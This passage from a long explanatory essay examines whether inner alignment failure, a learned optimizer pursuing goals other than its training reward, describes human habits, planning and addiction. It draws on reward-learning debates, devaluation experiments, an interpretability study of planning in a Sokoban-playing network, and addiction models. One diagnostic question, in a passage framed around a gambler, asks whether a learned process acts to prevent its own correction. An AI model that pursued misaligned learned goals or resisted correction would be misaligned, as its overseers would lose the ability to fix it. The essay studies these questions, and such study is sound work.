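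Collman accepted that such a criterion exists but denied that it was maximizing total reward. He could find no way to measure whether people maximize reward *in the moment* except by seeing what they do, which makes that claim empty. It would mean, for example, that someone works because the thought of working is currently more rewarding than the thought of having fun. He would call a learner misaligned only if its learning process should be expected to produce a maximizer of some quantity in the limit and the learner then failed to pursue that quantity robustly. He thought humans don't meet the first condition, because nothing makes them sample enough courses of action to learn to maximize reward.

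Turner answered that trained reinforcement learning agents usually don't maximize reward either. He took the objective encoded by a sugar circuit to be maximizing the circuit's own activity, which would make almost everyone misaligned. Collman took a steering system's objective to be whatever behaviour it tends to produce, in which case almost nobody could be misaligned. Nothing about the circuit itself seems to favour either reading.

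Turner is right that a criterion for reinforcement is enough to ask where learned goals came from, but it doesn't show that those goals are failures. Byrnes's sense of inner misalignment partly avoids this problem, because a man who wrongly expects to dislike olives has misjudged a reward even if neither he nor evolution aims to maximize reward.

Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, has challenged the idea of treating reward as an objective. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from the same idea as shard theory, that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. He argues that an agent will come to care about reward itself only if thoughts about reward were among those thoughts. If an agent gets reward for putting away rubbish in a blue room, for example, we don't expect it to end up wanting blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to want reward.

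Turner argues that real agents can't explore nearly enough to meet the conditions under which some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximizes reward. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world for a very rewarding drug. He also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce people who want genetic fitness.

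The essay is hard to reconcile with his argument against Collman, in which he treated maximal activity as the objective of a reward circuit. The essay says reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a goal. If so, a person who loves her friends and refuses to wirehead hasn't failed to meet any objective of the circuit.

Writers disagree about how far the essay applies to people. In 2023, Turner added that the essay addresses algorithms that reinforce actions without using a model to plan, although he expected to reach similar conclusions about many that do plan. He has always accepted that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over a pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the pseudonymous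 writer Gwern that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. Another critic says people choose, very approximately, whatever they estimate will bring the most future reward, but admits to knowing of no neuroscience that tests this directly.

A more recent proposal keeps a base objective but separates it from reward. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a conference talk, treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help us judge how far away a tree is but aren't what the judgment is about. If θ stands for whatever fixes basic value u<sub>θ</sub>, ordinary learning from prediction errors can still find the right values, provided that the signal is correct on average:

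$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_\theta(s, a, s').$$

If sugar produces a signal of 1 but has a basic value of 0.2, learning from the signal alone will lead a person to estimate its value at 1, no matter how many doughnuts she eats. But she can also correct the estimate by reasoning, as when she reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories and wants it less. On this view, refusing to wirehead means ignoring evidence one knows to be fake.

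This is a better explanation of why people reject the reward button than the view that they want reward for its own sake. But basic value is defined by its role in motivation, so Collman's objection to reward in the moment may apply to it too. Unless scientists can measure basic value separately from what people choose, we won't be able to tell a person with misleading rewards from one with unusual values.

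### Where one optimizer stops

Programmers can stop training a network, freeze its weights and examine the result. A brain's synapses keep changing while it acts, so there is no comparable point at which its learned algorithm is finished. The brain's parts also share machinery. In Byrnes's model, the same value function assesses both careful plans and habitual thoughts. The number of optimizers someone counts in a brain therefore depends partly on where they choose to draw the boundaries. One commenter pointed out that we could even describe a room as optimizing its thermostat.

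The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this choice central to his account of minds. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a thing predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, the thing has goals if such predictions work well enough. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, though one so abstract that the same device could regulate the water in a tub or the speed of a car. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and mentioned Dennett's approach as an alternative to his own, which is to look for a search inside the system.

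A coauthor of the 2019 paper replied to Barnett that people's goals are more than a stance an observer takes, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes that function as goals and people experience their own motivations directly. The argument from neuroscience is stronger, because introspection has limits.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to make such judgments precise in *Discovering Agents*, which defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A heating thermostat wired to a cooler would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat by itself fails this test. A driver whose steering was reversed would crash at first but might adapt with practice, so her lane-keeping would fail the test after a minute but could pass after a month. Because brains never stop learning, there is no obviously correct length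 of time to wait.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice between n options, a simple version of their measure is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p_\beta(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\big], \qquad p_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)},$$

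where U is the supposed goal and β is how reliably the system pursues it. If the woman on her way to work turns towards the bakery on 75% of mornings, the goal of getting a pastry scores 0.19 bits out of a possible 1. She gets the same score whether she plans the turn or makes it from habit, so this measure can't identify an optimizer in the strict sense.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, argues that any measure of agency depends on a choice of reference frame. An observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, which events count as its own actions, and which goals are too trivial to include. If trivial goals counted, we could credit a falling rock with the goal of falling.

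This makes it unlikely that anyone will discover a single correct number of agents in a brain, but some ways of dividing it are still better than others. When Hattori and colleagues silenced orbitofrontal cortex, their mice stopped using recent rewards to choose a side, and that result didn't depend on anyone's stance. A boundary that predicts the effects of such interventions is closer to a real division in the brain than one that only makes a person's story easier to tell.

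### If we speak of learned goals instead

Barnett proposed talking about *malign generalization* instead of mesa-optimizers. In malign generalization, a system trained for one result competently produces a different one that is worse than complete failure. The coauthor who answered him was willing to stop describing agents as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it, and Barnett's term doesn't mention goals. The phrase "a learned goal that generalizes badly" is a reasonable compromise, because it refers to goals without requiring that the system perform a search.

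The claim about evolution still holds almost entirely after this change, because people use contraception and eat too much sugar whether or not they rank their options by an explicit objective. However, the goals involved are partly innate rather than entirely learned during a person's lifetime.

The claim that learning within a life builds a new optimizer doesn't survive as stated, because the new phrase doesn't specify what does the planning. A weaker claim survives, that people learn to value things in one set of circumstances and keep pursuing them in others, where those things no longer bring the rewards that made people value them. Byrnes, who thinks the planner is innate, can accept this, and so can someone who thinks experience built it.

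On this view, what seemed to be rival optimizers are rival learned goals. These can still pull someone in two directions, but we can no longer assume that each one plans, bargains or resists removal. Those predictions depended on each one running a search, and without that, each prediction would need its own evidence.

The weaker phrase also doesn't specify what "badly" means. A goal can generalize badly by the standard of innate reward, genetic fitness or what the person endorses. The woman in Byrnes's example who avoids the alien's drug does badly only by the standard of innate reward. The phrase doesn't identify a shared mechanism either. A goal might persist because the person has never encountered evidence against it, because avoiding that evidence brings relief, or because a drug keeps reinforcing it. These causes would call for different treatments, as the different causes of dropsy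 did.

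## How to tell a misaligned optimizer from other faults

Self-defeating behaviour has many possible causes, so anyone who blames it on an inner alignment failure needs signs that distinguish this cause from the others. Suppose a man has decided to give up online poker because it is costing him his rent money, but he still plays most nights. His behaviour could have at least six causes, and only a misaligned learned optimizer is an inner alignment failure in the strict sense. The table is this reference's own synthesis.

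| Explanation | What is happening in the poker player | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned learned optimizer | Learning has built a process that searches for ways to keep him playing | He finds new ways to play when someone blocks the old ones, even if he knows the odds and playing no longer brings reward |
| Habit that outlives its use | After dinner he opens his laptop and goes to the site while thinking about something else | Moving the laptop stops him, and he doesn't look for another way to play |
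| Corrupted reward signal | A medicine raises his dopamine, so each hand registers as better than it was | The urge starts with the medicine and fades after he stops taking it |
| Innate reward that no longer serves fitness | Unpredictable wins excite almost everyone, and the site supplies hundreds a night | Most people with the same access feel some of the same pull |
| Sound goals with faulty beliefs | He wants to pay the rent and thinks he is due for a win | He stops once he understands the real odds |
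| Conflict among innate drives or time horizons | Tonight's excitement outweighs next month's rent | His preference changes with the time of day: he blocks the site in the morning and unblocks it at night |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, an innate thrill may have built the habit, and a false belief about the odds may keep it going. In Byrnes's looser sense, the old habit and the false belief can also count as inner misalignment, because both may involve a learned value that overestimates the reward of playing.

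### Five questions to ask of any case

These questions are also this reference's synthesis, although psychologists have established tests for some of them.

1. *Was the goal learned?* The salt-starved rats approached the salt lever although they had only ever found its salt disgusting, so learning in the experiment hadn't made salt attractive.
2. *Does the behaviour find new means when someone blocks the old ones?* If the poker player's wife takes the laptop to work, a habit of opening it has nothing to act on. A search would turn up his phone.
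3. *Does it stop when the outcome loses its value?* If the site switches to play money and he carries on as before, either he wasn't playing for money or he wasn't considering the outcome.
4. *Does the goal persist when reward no longer supports it?* If his interest fades after a few dull weeks, his goal was probably just a slightly outdated estimate of reward.
5. *Does the process act to prevent its own correction?* He might avoid the one friend who could talk him out of playing.

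The sign in the fifth question is the most alarming but also one of the least specific. The woman who avoids the alien's drug protects her values from change, and the poker player does something similar when he blocks the site in the morning. But a simple mesa-optimizer might not foresee its own correction.

Even a case that fits a misaligned optimizer on all five questions wouldn't establish the strict claim. An innate planner that had learned to value poker for its own sake would also look for new ways to play, and might avoid the friend. Researchers need evidence from inside the brain to tell the two apart.

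### Changing the value of an outcome

Psychologists usually test the third question with *outcome devaluation*, which means spoiling a reward after an animal has learned to work for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats ill after they ate the pellets.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat can press a lever for food pellets or pull a chain for sugar water. After training, the rat eats pellets until it is full. The experimenters then offer it the lever and the chain again, but neither delivers anything.

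Suppose that one response in ten paid off during training, and that each reward was worth 1 to the rat. A habit learner has stored a value of 0.1 for both actions. A planner multiplies the chance of each outcome by what the outcome is worth now. If a pellet is worth only 0.2 to a rat that is full of pellets, the planner gets

$$\text{lever: } 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02, \qquad \text{chain: } 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

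The planner therefore prefers the chain, while the habit learner presses the lever as readily as it pulls the chain. If the lever still delivered pellets, the habit learner would soon find that they had lost their appeal, and we could no longer tell it from the planner. The test includes the chain for comparison, because a full rat may do less of everything.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes another way to control for fullness. Before each test, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or a different flavour, and they drank about the same amount both times. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other one, so they were taking the outcome into account.

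*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward alone and changes whether the action helps to get it. The standard measure is the chance of the outcome O after action A, minus its chance without A:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{not } A).$$

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had students press a key to earn coins on a screen. During training, students had a 60% chance of coins in each second they pressed and no chance in the others, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. Then, without warning, the chance of coins in a second without a press rose to 90%, which lowered ΔP to 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. In a two-minute block, a student who pressed every second could now expect about 72 rewards, and one who never pressed could expect 108. Students who were pressing to earn coins should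 therefore stop, while those pressing out of habit should continue.

### What passing or failing shows

An animal that passes a devaluation test isn't acting from pure habit, but it may not be searching either. Momennejad (2017) describes an intermediate method called the *successor representation*, which stores predictions about which states will follow from the current one. If M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to visit state s′ after s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there, the value of s is

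$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, R(s').$$

Suppose the woman on her way to work has stored the prediction that turning at the junction leads to a pastry. If she stops liking pastry, R falls and turning immediately loses its appeal, without her having to imagine the route. But if she learns that the street beyond the junction now leads only to a car park, M is out of date and she may still turn. A planner would work out where the street now leads and drive on. In two experiments, Momennejad found that people adjusted more flexibly to changed rewards than to changed sequences of events, as this method predicts. Changing the route to a reward is therefore a better test for search than changing the reward.

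Failing a devaluation test is also ambiguous. If the poker player keeps playing for play money, the cause could be a habit or a learned optimizer that seeks to stay in the game. To test for a misaligned optimizer, researchers would have to devalue whatever it seeks, and they may not know what that is.

### The difficulty of producing habits in the laboratory

Rats that have pressed a lever for long enough often keep pressing after the reward has lost its value. This is the classic evidence that repetition turns planned actions into habits. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried to produce the same change in healthy people and failed in five experiments.

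In the first, students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response only twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would get no more shocks. The extra practice didn't make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

In the last of these, people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn. One group trained for one day and averaged about 2,100 presses, while another trained for three days and averaged about 11,400. They then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Both groups cut back on pressing for that snack to a similar extent. In a faster test with 27 chances to press for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

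Molinero and colleagues also found no effect of extra practice when they tested with contingency degradation. Their students practised with one symbol in 24 blocks and with another in only six. Once pressing became counterproductive, the students cut it from about 90% of the available seconds to under 40% for both symbols. Two further experiments gave the same result. The animal evidence is mixed too. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training in many studies.

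A 2009 experiment found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, but three research groups failed to replicate it. In two of those groups' studies, many participants kept pressing for the unwanted food after just one day of training, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits almost immediately. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the less surprising explanation that people who are full may still want to earn food for later, or may press because they are bored. These people would be pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenters assumed.

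To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. This time, 71 of 107 people clearly adjusted their behaviour. The other 36 tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant than those 71 did, which suggests that the devaluation hadn't fully worked on them. But the correlation between how well devaluation worked and how much behaviour changed was only 0.32, and it was even lower in the two earlier groups. Failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence.

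Other methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone app did make people less sensitive to devaluation, although those who engaged most with the app were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants and hadn't yet compared the results with people's habits in daily life. In other experiments, people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly but flexibly when they had more time.

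This suggests that people do form habits but can usually override them when they have time to think. If so, someone who fails a devaluation test might have an unusually strong habit or an unusually weak ability to override an ordinary one. De Wit and colleagues emphasize that the test can't distinguish these two explanations, which complicates its use with psychiatric patients.

### Habits that look like plans, and plans that look like habits

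The two-step task was meant to test planning more directly, because planners and habit learners should react differently when a reward follows a rare transition. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated several kinds of player and showed that some can behave like planners without looking ahead.

One of these players treats the last trial as a cue and learns a fixed response to each combination of state and outcome, such as a reward in the first state. Another keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed action for each case. Both look like planners, even under more sophisticated analyses of their choices.

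Strategies that only look like planning are most convincing in a simplified version of the two-step task, in which each first choice leads to its usual state 80% of the time and the two states swap between high and low odds of reward. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network learned a very similar version. Because the network had memory, it could easily have learned to track which state was better instead of planning.

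Players have less reason to plan in the original version. Akam and colleagues' simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials there and their habit learner on 55.8%, compared with 64.9% and 59.4% in the simplified version. But the change that made planning worthwhile also made it easier for a player who isn't planning to look like one who is. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, similarly found that small changes to the design can make a pure habit learner produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning.

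The opposite mistake is also possible. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, showed that people who plan with a mistaken model of the task can look as though they are partly relying on habit. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they set out to study habits but got results that neither habit nor planning could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects, and the signs of habit learning disappeared.

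This is a laboratory case of sound goals with faulty beliefs. The participants wanted the reward and planned how to get it, but some of them misunderstood how the task worked. The poker player may also have a false belief, so we should ask him what he thinks his chances are before attributing his losses to a misaligned part of his brain.

### Reading and editing a plan in an artificial network

Behaviour can mislead in both directions, so stronger evidence of planning has to come from inside the system. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports such evidence from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned from reward, without being given an explicit model of the game or a search procedure. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting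 their consequences, and acted on them.

They first looked for the plans. In each of the network's three layers, 32 numbers correspond to each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from these numbers whether the player would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. If **g** is the list of 32 numbers, the probe scores each possible answer k by

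$$\ell_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{g},$$

where **w**<sub>k</sub> is a list of weights it has learned for that answer. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. When the researchers put the predictions for all the squares together, they usually got connected routes from boxes to targets.

The network also changed its routes as it computed. It extended some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted the player's moves more accurately. During training, such plans emerged at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more puzzles with extra thinking time.

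Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

$$\mathbf{g} \leftarrow \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

When they edited the last layer, the player walked the long way and still solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% when they used weights from random probes. When they edited the route for a box, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. Results from the random edits varied widely, especially for walking, but the box result is hard to explain unless the network uses these representations to decide where to go.

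This is much better evidence of planning than the choices of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network, and it shows that reward alone can train a network to plan. It doesn't show that every network trained this way will plan, and Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples.

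The experiment also does not show misalignment. Bush and colleagues changed the player's route but not its goal, and it kept trying to get boxes onto targets, which its training had rewarded. To find a misaligned optimizer, they would have had to identify what ranks the player's plans and show that it ranks them by something other than the reward.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests whether language models prepare for a coming word, for example by choosing "an" because the next noun will start with a vowel. In two mid-sized models, changing the internal features that seemed to represent this plan affected whether the model wrote "an" when it was needed. Smaller models rarely had such features. Preparing for one word is a kind of planning, but it doesn't require comparing several options.

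A trained probe may do some of the computation that researchers then attribute to the network. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring how much information a model's earlier internal states share with its later ones. The models encoded alternatives to the answer they eventually gave, to a degree that depended on the model and the difficulty of the task. This is closer to search, though a model could encode alternatives without ranking them by a goal.

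### What an equivalent in brains would need

A similar experiment on an animal would need a task that no fixed rule can solve. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a promising one, a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so the animal can't rely on a fixed link between where it found reward and what to do next. Because the transitions and rewards change independently, researchers can distinguish neural activity that predicts a state from activity that predicts a reward.

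The researchers would then have to decode the animal's plan before it acted and replace it with another. The animal should then competently carry out the new plan. Switching a region off, as Hattori and colleagues did, isn't enough to test this.

To show that experience built the planner, researchers would also have to follow animals from before the animals could plan, and show that blocking synaptic change in the relevant region stops planning from developing but leaves simpler learning intact. Hattori and colleagues' experiment did part of this, but their task didn't require planning.

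Finally, to show misalignment, the researchers would need to find activity that ranks plans, and a case in which it ranks a less rewarding plan above one the animal knows is more rewarding. They would also need to show that the animal chose the less rewarding plan because of the learned goal, not because a habit or an innate drive interfered.

All this is much harder in a brain than in a network. Bush and colleagues could read every number in their network and run the same puzzle from the same starting state with and without an edit. Nobody can record every neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex or return the monkey to exactly the state it was in before a choice.

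### Desires that feel alien

The poker player may say that the urge to play doesn't feel like his own. Psychiatrists call a desire *ego-dystonic* if it feels contrary to what the person endorses wanting, and *ego-syntonic* if it feels consistent with that. An ego-dystonic desire is weak evidence of a second agent with its own goal, because the feeling depends on whether the person approves of the desire. From that we can infer little about where the desire came from or whether any search process is working to satisfy it.

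For example, a man might gamble contentedly for years and then join a religion that forbids it. His desire to gamble could then feel alien, although neither the desire nor the process that produces it has changed. Hunger can feel just as unwelcome to someone who is fasting, and we can explain hunger without a learned optimizer.

A misaligned optimizer might also feel natural. If a learned process had influenced someone's plans since childhood, its goal would probably be part of how she sees herself. The writer who loves good sentences doesn't feel that this love is foreign to her, even if it no longer brings her any reward. An urge that feels alien would support the hypothesis only if misaligned optimizers produced that feeling more often than habits, innate drives and the other explanations do, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

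People can also misjudge what controls their behaviour. In de Wit and colleagues' last experiment, people who had trained for three days agreed more strongly than the others that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". This was only one of four questions about automaticity, and the overall scores didn't differ significantly. But they stopped pressing for the snack they no longer wanted as readily as people who had trained for one day. An action can therefore come to feel more automatic while its consequences still control it.

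## Addiction

Addiction may be the most natural example of a learned goal going wrong, because many drugs act on dopamine, the signal thought to train the brain. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing dopamine, while nicotine and heroin raise it less directly. If dopamine carries the reward prediction error, these drugs can falsify the training signal. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish worked out how this would affect an ordinary reward learner.

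### When a drug adds to the prediction error

With food, the learned value rises until it matches the reward, and then the error is zero and learning stops. Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, supposed that a drug also causes a surge of dopamine that no prediction can cancel. For an action that leads straight to the drug, we can write the error and the learning rule as

$$\delta = \max(R - V + D,\ D), \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta,$$

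where R is the drug's ordinary reward, V is the learned value, D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine and α is the learning rate. The error can never fall below D.

Suppose R is 1, D is 0.5, α is 0.1 and V starts at zero. A natural reward of the same size has no D, so its value levels off at 1. The drug's value passes 1 on the eleventh use. After that, R − V is negative, so the error stays at 0.5 and the value rises by 0.05 with every use. After 100 uses it is about 5.5, although the drug is no more rewarding than at first.

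This growth depends on the minimum in the formula. If the drug simply added D to the error, the value would stop rising at R + D, or 1.5, which is still too high.

In the model, R explains why people start taking the drug and D explains why some of them later can't stop. Someone who takes a drug because of R has correctly learned that it is rewarding, which is why Byrnes's example of an inner alignment failure is the woman who avoids the drug. But if V is 5.5 and R is 1, the value function badly overestimates the reward, which is a failure in Byrnes's sense. This assumes that D is a fault in the training signal rather than more reward, and we can't tell which it is from a burst of dopamine alone. In Hubinger's strict sense there is no failure either way, because the model stores values and doesn't search.

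Redish's simulations used a much smaller D of 0.025. The simulated users still chose the drug less often when the alternative reward was larger, but the alternative had less effect on them after 750 to 1,000 choices than after 250 to 500. They also responded less to price when buying the drug than when buying natural rewards. Redish disagrees here with the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. Their theory of *rational addiction* says that users weigh harms and benefits over time and remain addicted because quitting hurts now and the benefits come later. Redish takes their theory to predict that users respond to the price of drugs about as much as to other prices, whereas his own predicts that they respond to it less and less.

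He thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows without limit. In another simulation, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, and all the values stayed finite. With the numbers above, the later increases would then add up to less than 5, however long the person kept using.

### The blocking test

Redish's model predicts that drugs should not produce *blocking*, a standard effect in learning experiments. Suppose a rat learns that a light means food. The experimenter then starts playing a tone along with the light, and the food comes as before. The rat learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. If the reward is a drug instead of food, the model always leaves an error of at least D, so the rat should learn about the tone as well.

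Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tried this with cocaine in 2007 and found normal blocking. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes another failed prediction. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model implies that the remaining lever should keep gaining value, since even a small dose adds dopamine, but the results didn't fit that prediction.

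*The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) suggests that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine keeps dopamine around for longer but inhibits the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases those neurons' brief bursts of firing, which seem to carry the prediction error. This may be right, but it doesn't rescue the original model, because Redish built it on assumptions about cocaine.

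In their own experiment, 134 rats received either food or nicotine as the reward. Afterwards, the rats could press a lever that turned on the second cue, and the researchers measured what share of all presses went to that lever. A share of 0.5 means the rat has no preference for the lever. With food, the share was 0.69 when nothing had blocked the second cue and 0.59 when the first cue already predicted the food. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57, so there was no sign of blocking.

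But 0.55 isn't reliably different from 0.5. The nicotine rats had learned so little about the second cue that there was hardly anything to block. Jaffe and colleagues then looked only at the quarter of rats that had responded most to the first cue. The share fell from 0.92 for the first cue to 0.66 for the second in eight rats trained with food, and from 0.91 to 0.74 in seven trained with nicotine. Only the drop in the food group was statistically significant. Redish later described the high responders' results as "exactly as predicted", which is too generous, because a nonsignificant drop of 0.17 in seven rats is poor evidence that there was no drop.

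He was more accurate in predicting that dopamine in trained animals would rise twice, once at the cue and again when the drug arrives. Researchers have since observed both surges, but they also found that the surges occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which his model didn't predict.

Redish's current explanation for the failures is that only a minority of animals become addicted. Most rats that can give themselves a drug stop when getting it becomes too hard or unpleasant, but a few persist, in a proportion similar to that of human users who become addicted. The runaway value might exist only in these few. Researchers could test this by checking whether the rats that persist are the same ones that don't show blocking, but nobody knew the answer when Redish wrote in 2021.

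### How users can disagree with what they do

An addict may take a drug while sincerely telling his friends that he shouldn't. In experiments, addicts who respond strongly to drug-related choices often rate the drug low. Researchers call this the *self-described mistake*. Redish's model has trouble explaining it because each action has only one value, so when the value of taking the drug is high, the model has no way to represent the addict's disapproval.

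Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, proposed a model in which the brain values an action at several levels of abstraction. Brewing tea, for example, is a single step in an abstract plan, but it consists of smaller steps, such as boiling water and putting tea in the pot, which consist of movements. Each level learns its own value for the action and takes its training signal partly from the more abstract level above it. Keramati and Gutkin think this signal passes along a chain of dopamine connections from the ventral striatum, which handles the abstract plan, to the dorsolateral striatum, which handles practised movements.

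If a drug adds D each time the signal passes down a level, the error accumulates. Leaving out the details of learning, the value k levels below the top is roughly

$$Q_k = r - c + kD,$$

where r is the reward and c is the cost of a punishment that follows it. In the simulation that Keramati and Gutkin (2012) reported in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, r was 10, D was 2 and the punishment was 16. With five levels, the top one would value the drug at −6 and the bottom one at +2. Food with the same punishment has no D, so every level would value it at −6.

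The level with the most certain values controls behavior. At first this is an abstract level, which learns quickly, so a new user who suffers badly from the drug gives it up. The detailed levels learn slowly but become more precise, and after long practice they take over. By then they assign the drug too high a value, so the person takes it despite knowing that this is a mistake.

The model fits recordings that Willuhn and colleagues made from rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A cue for cocaine soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but did so in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training. If the ventral striatum was damaged on one side of the brain, the dorsolateral release didn't develop on that side. The model also predicts blocking after long training, because the value at each level settles instead of growing forever.

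Keramati and Gutkin's results come from one simulated animal. A more demanding test is their prediction that if punishment starts to follow cocaine after long use, the cue should push dopamine below baseline in the ventral striatum but keep it above baseline in the dorsolateral striatum. Finding this pattern would be good evidence that two parts of one brain value the same drug in opposite ways.

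The simulation still wouldn't be evidence of two optimizers. Its lower levels are habit learners with stored values, so they can favour the drug without looking for ways to get it. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the top level could plan, but in their account it is the level that values the drug correctly.

### Wanting without liking

Another explanation of why people take drugs they no longer enjoy starts from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats and people repeatedly stimulated certain places in their own brains with an electric current. The people reported that the places they stimulated most weren't always the ones that felt best.

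Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated the two effects in rats. (Berridge also coauthored the salt experiment that Byrnes uses, with a different Robinson.) They measured pleasure from the rats' faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Changing the rats' dopamine changed how much they sought a reward but not their expressions. Changing their opioid signals did alter the expressions. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would have starved if nobody had fed them, yet they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths.

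Berridge and Robinson call the pleasure of a reward *liking* and the pull towards it *wanting*, or *incentive salience*. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system hypersensitive, so the sight of a pipe or a dealer's street triggers an intense urge even if the drug gives less pleasure than it used to. In the formula for salt hunger, this would be like κ staying high for drug cues whatever the body needs.

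The pull of a drug doesn't seem to require deliberately thinking about it. *Prelude to Passion* reports that pictures of cocaine activated reward circuits in users' brains even when they hadn't consciously seen the pictures. It attributes this to the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a bell. People who have never used cocaine don't respond to such cues, so the response must come from experience.

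Incentive salience and Redish's model overlap more than they may appear to. Redish noted that his value function is closer to wanting than to liking, because it guides choices and doesn't represent pleasure. In his model, the fault occurs during learning, as each dose adds to the value the user has learned. In incentive salience, it can occur when the user meets a cue, because a hypersensitive system can exaggerate the wanting that the cue triggers even if everything the user learned was accurate.

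Wanting without liking doesn't by itself show an inner alignment failure. Reward in the sense used here isn't pleasure, so a person's learned value for a drug may still match its reward after the drug stops pleasing him. It is a failure in Byrnes's sense if the urge exceeds the reward that the drug will bring. The urge also isn't a search, though it might make a user start planning, and that planning could be the same kind he uses for everything else.

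### Habit, or a goal pursued in distress

In 2005, Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argued that drug use starts as a choice and gradually becomes a habit and then a compulsion, as control shifts from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. Rats that work for cocaine, amphetamine or alcohol often keep pressing the lever after the outcome has lost its value, the standard sign of a habit. Piray and colleagues later simulated the shift by assuming that drugs disrupt planning and speed up habit learning.

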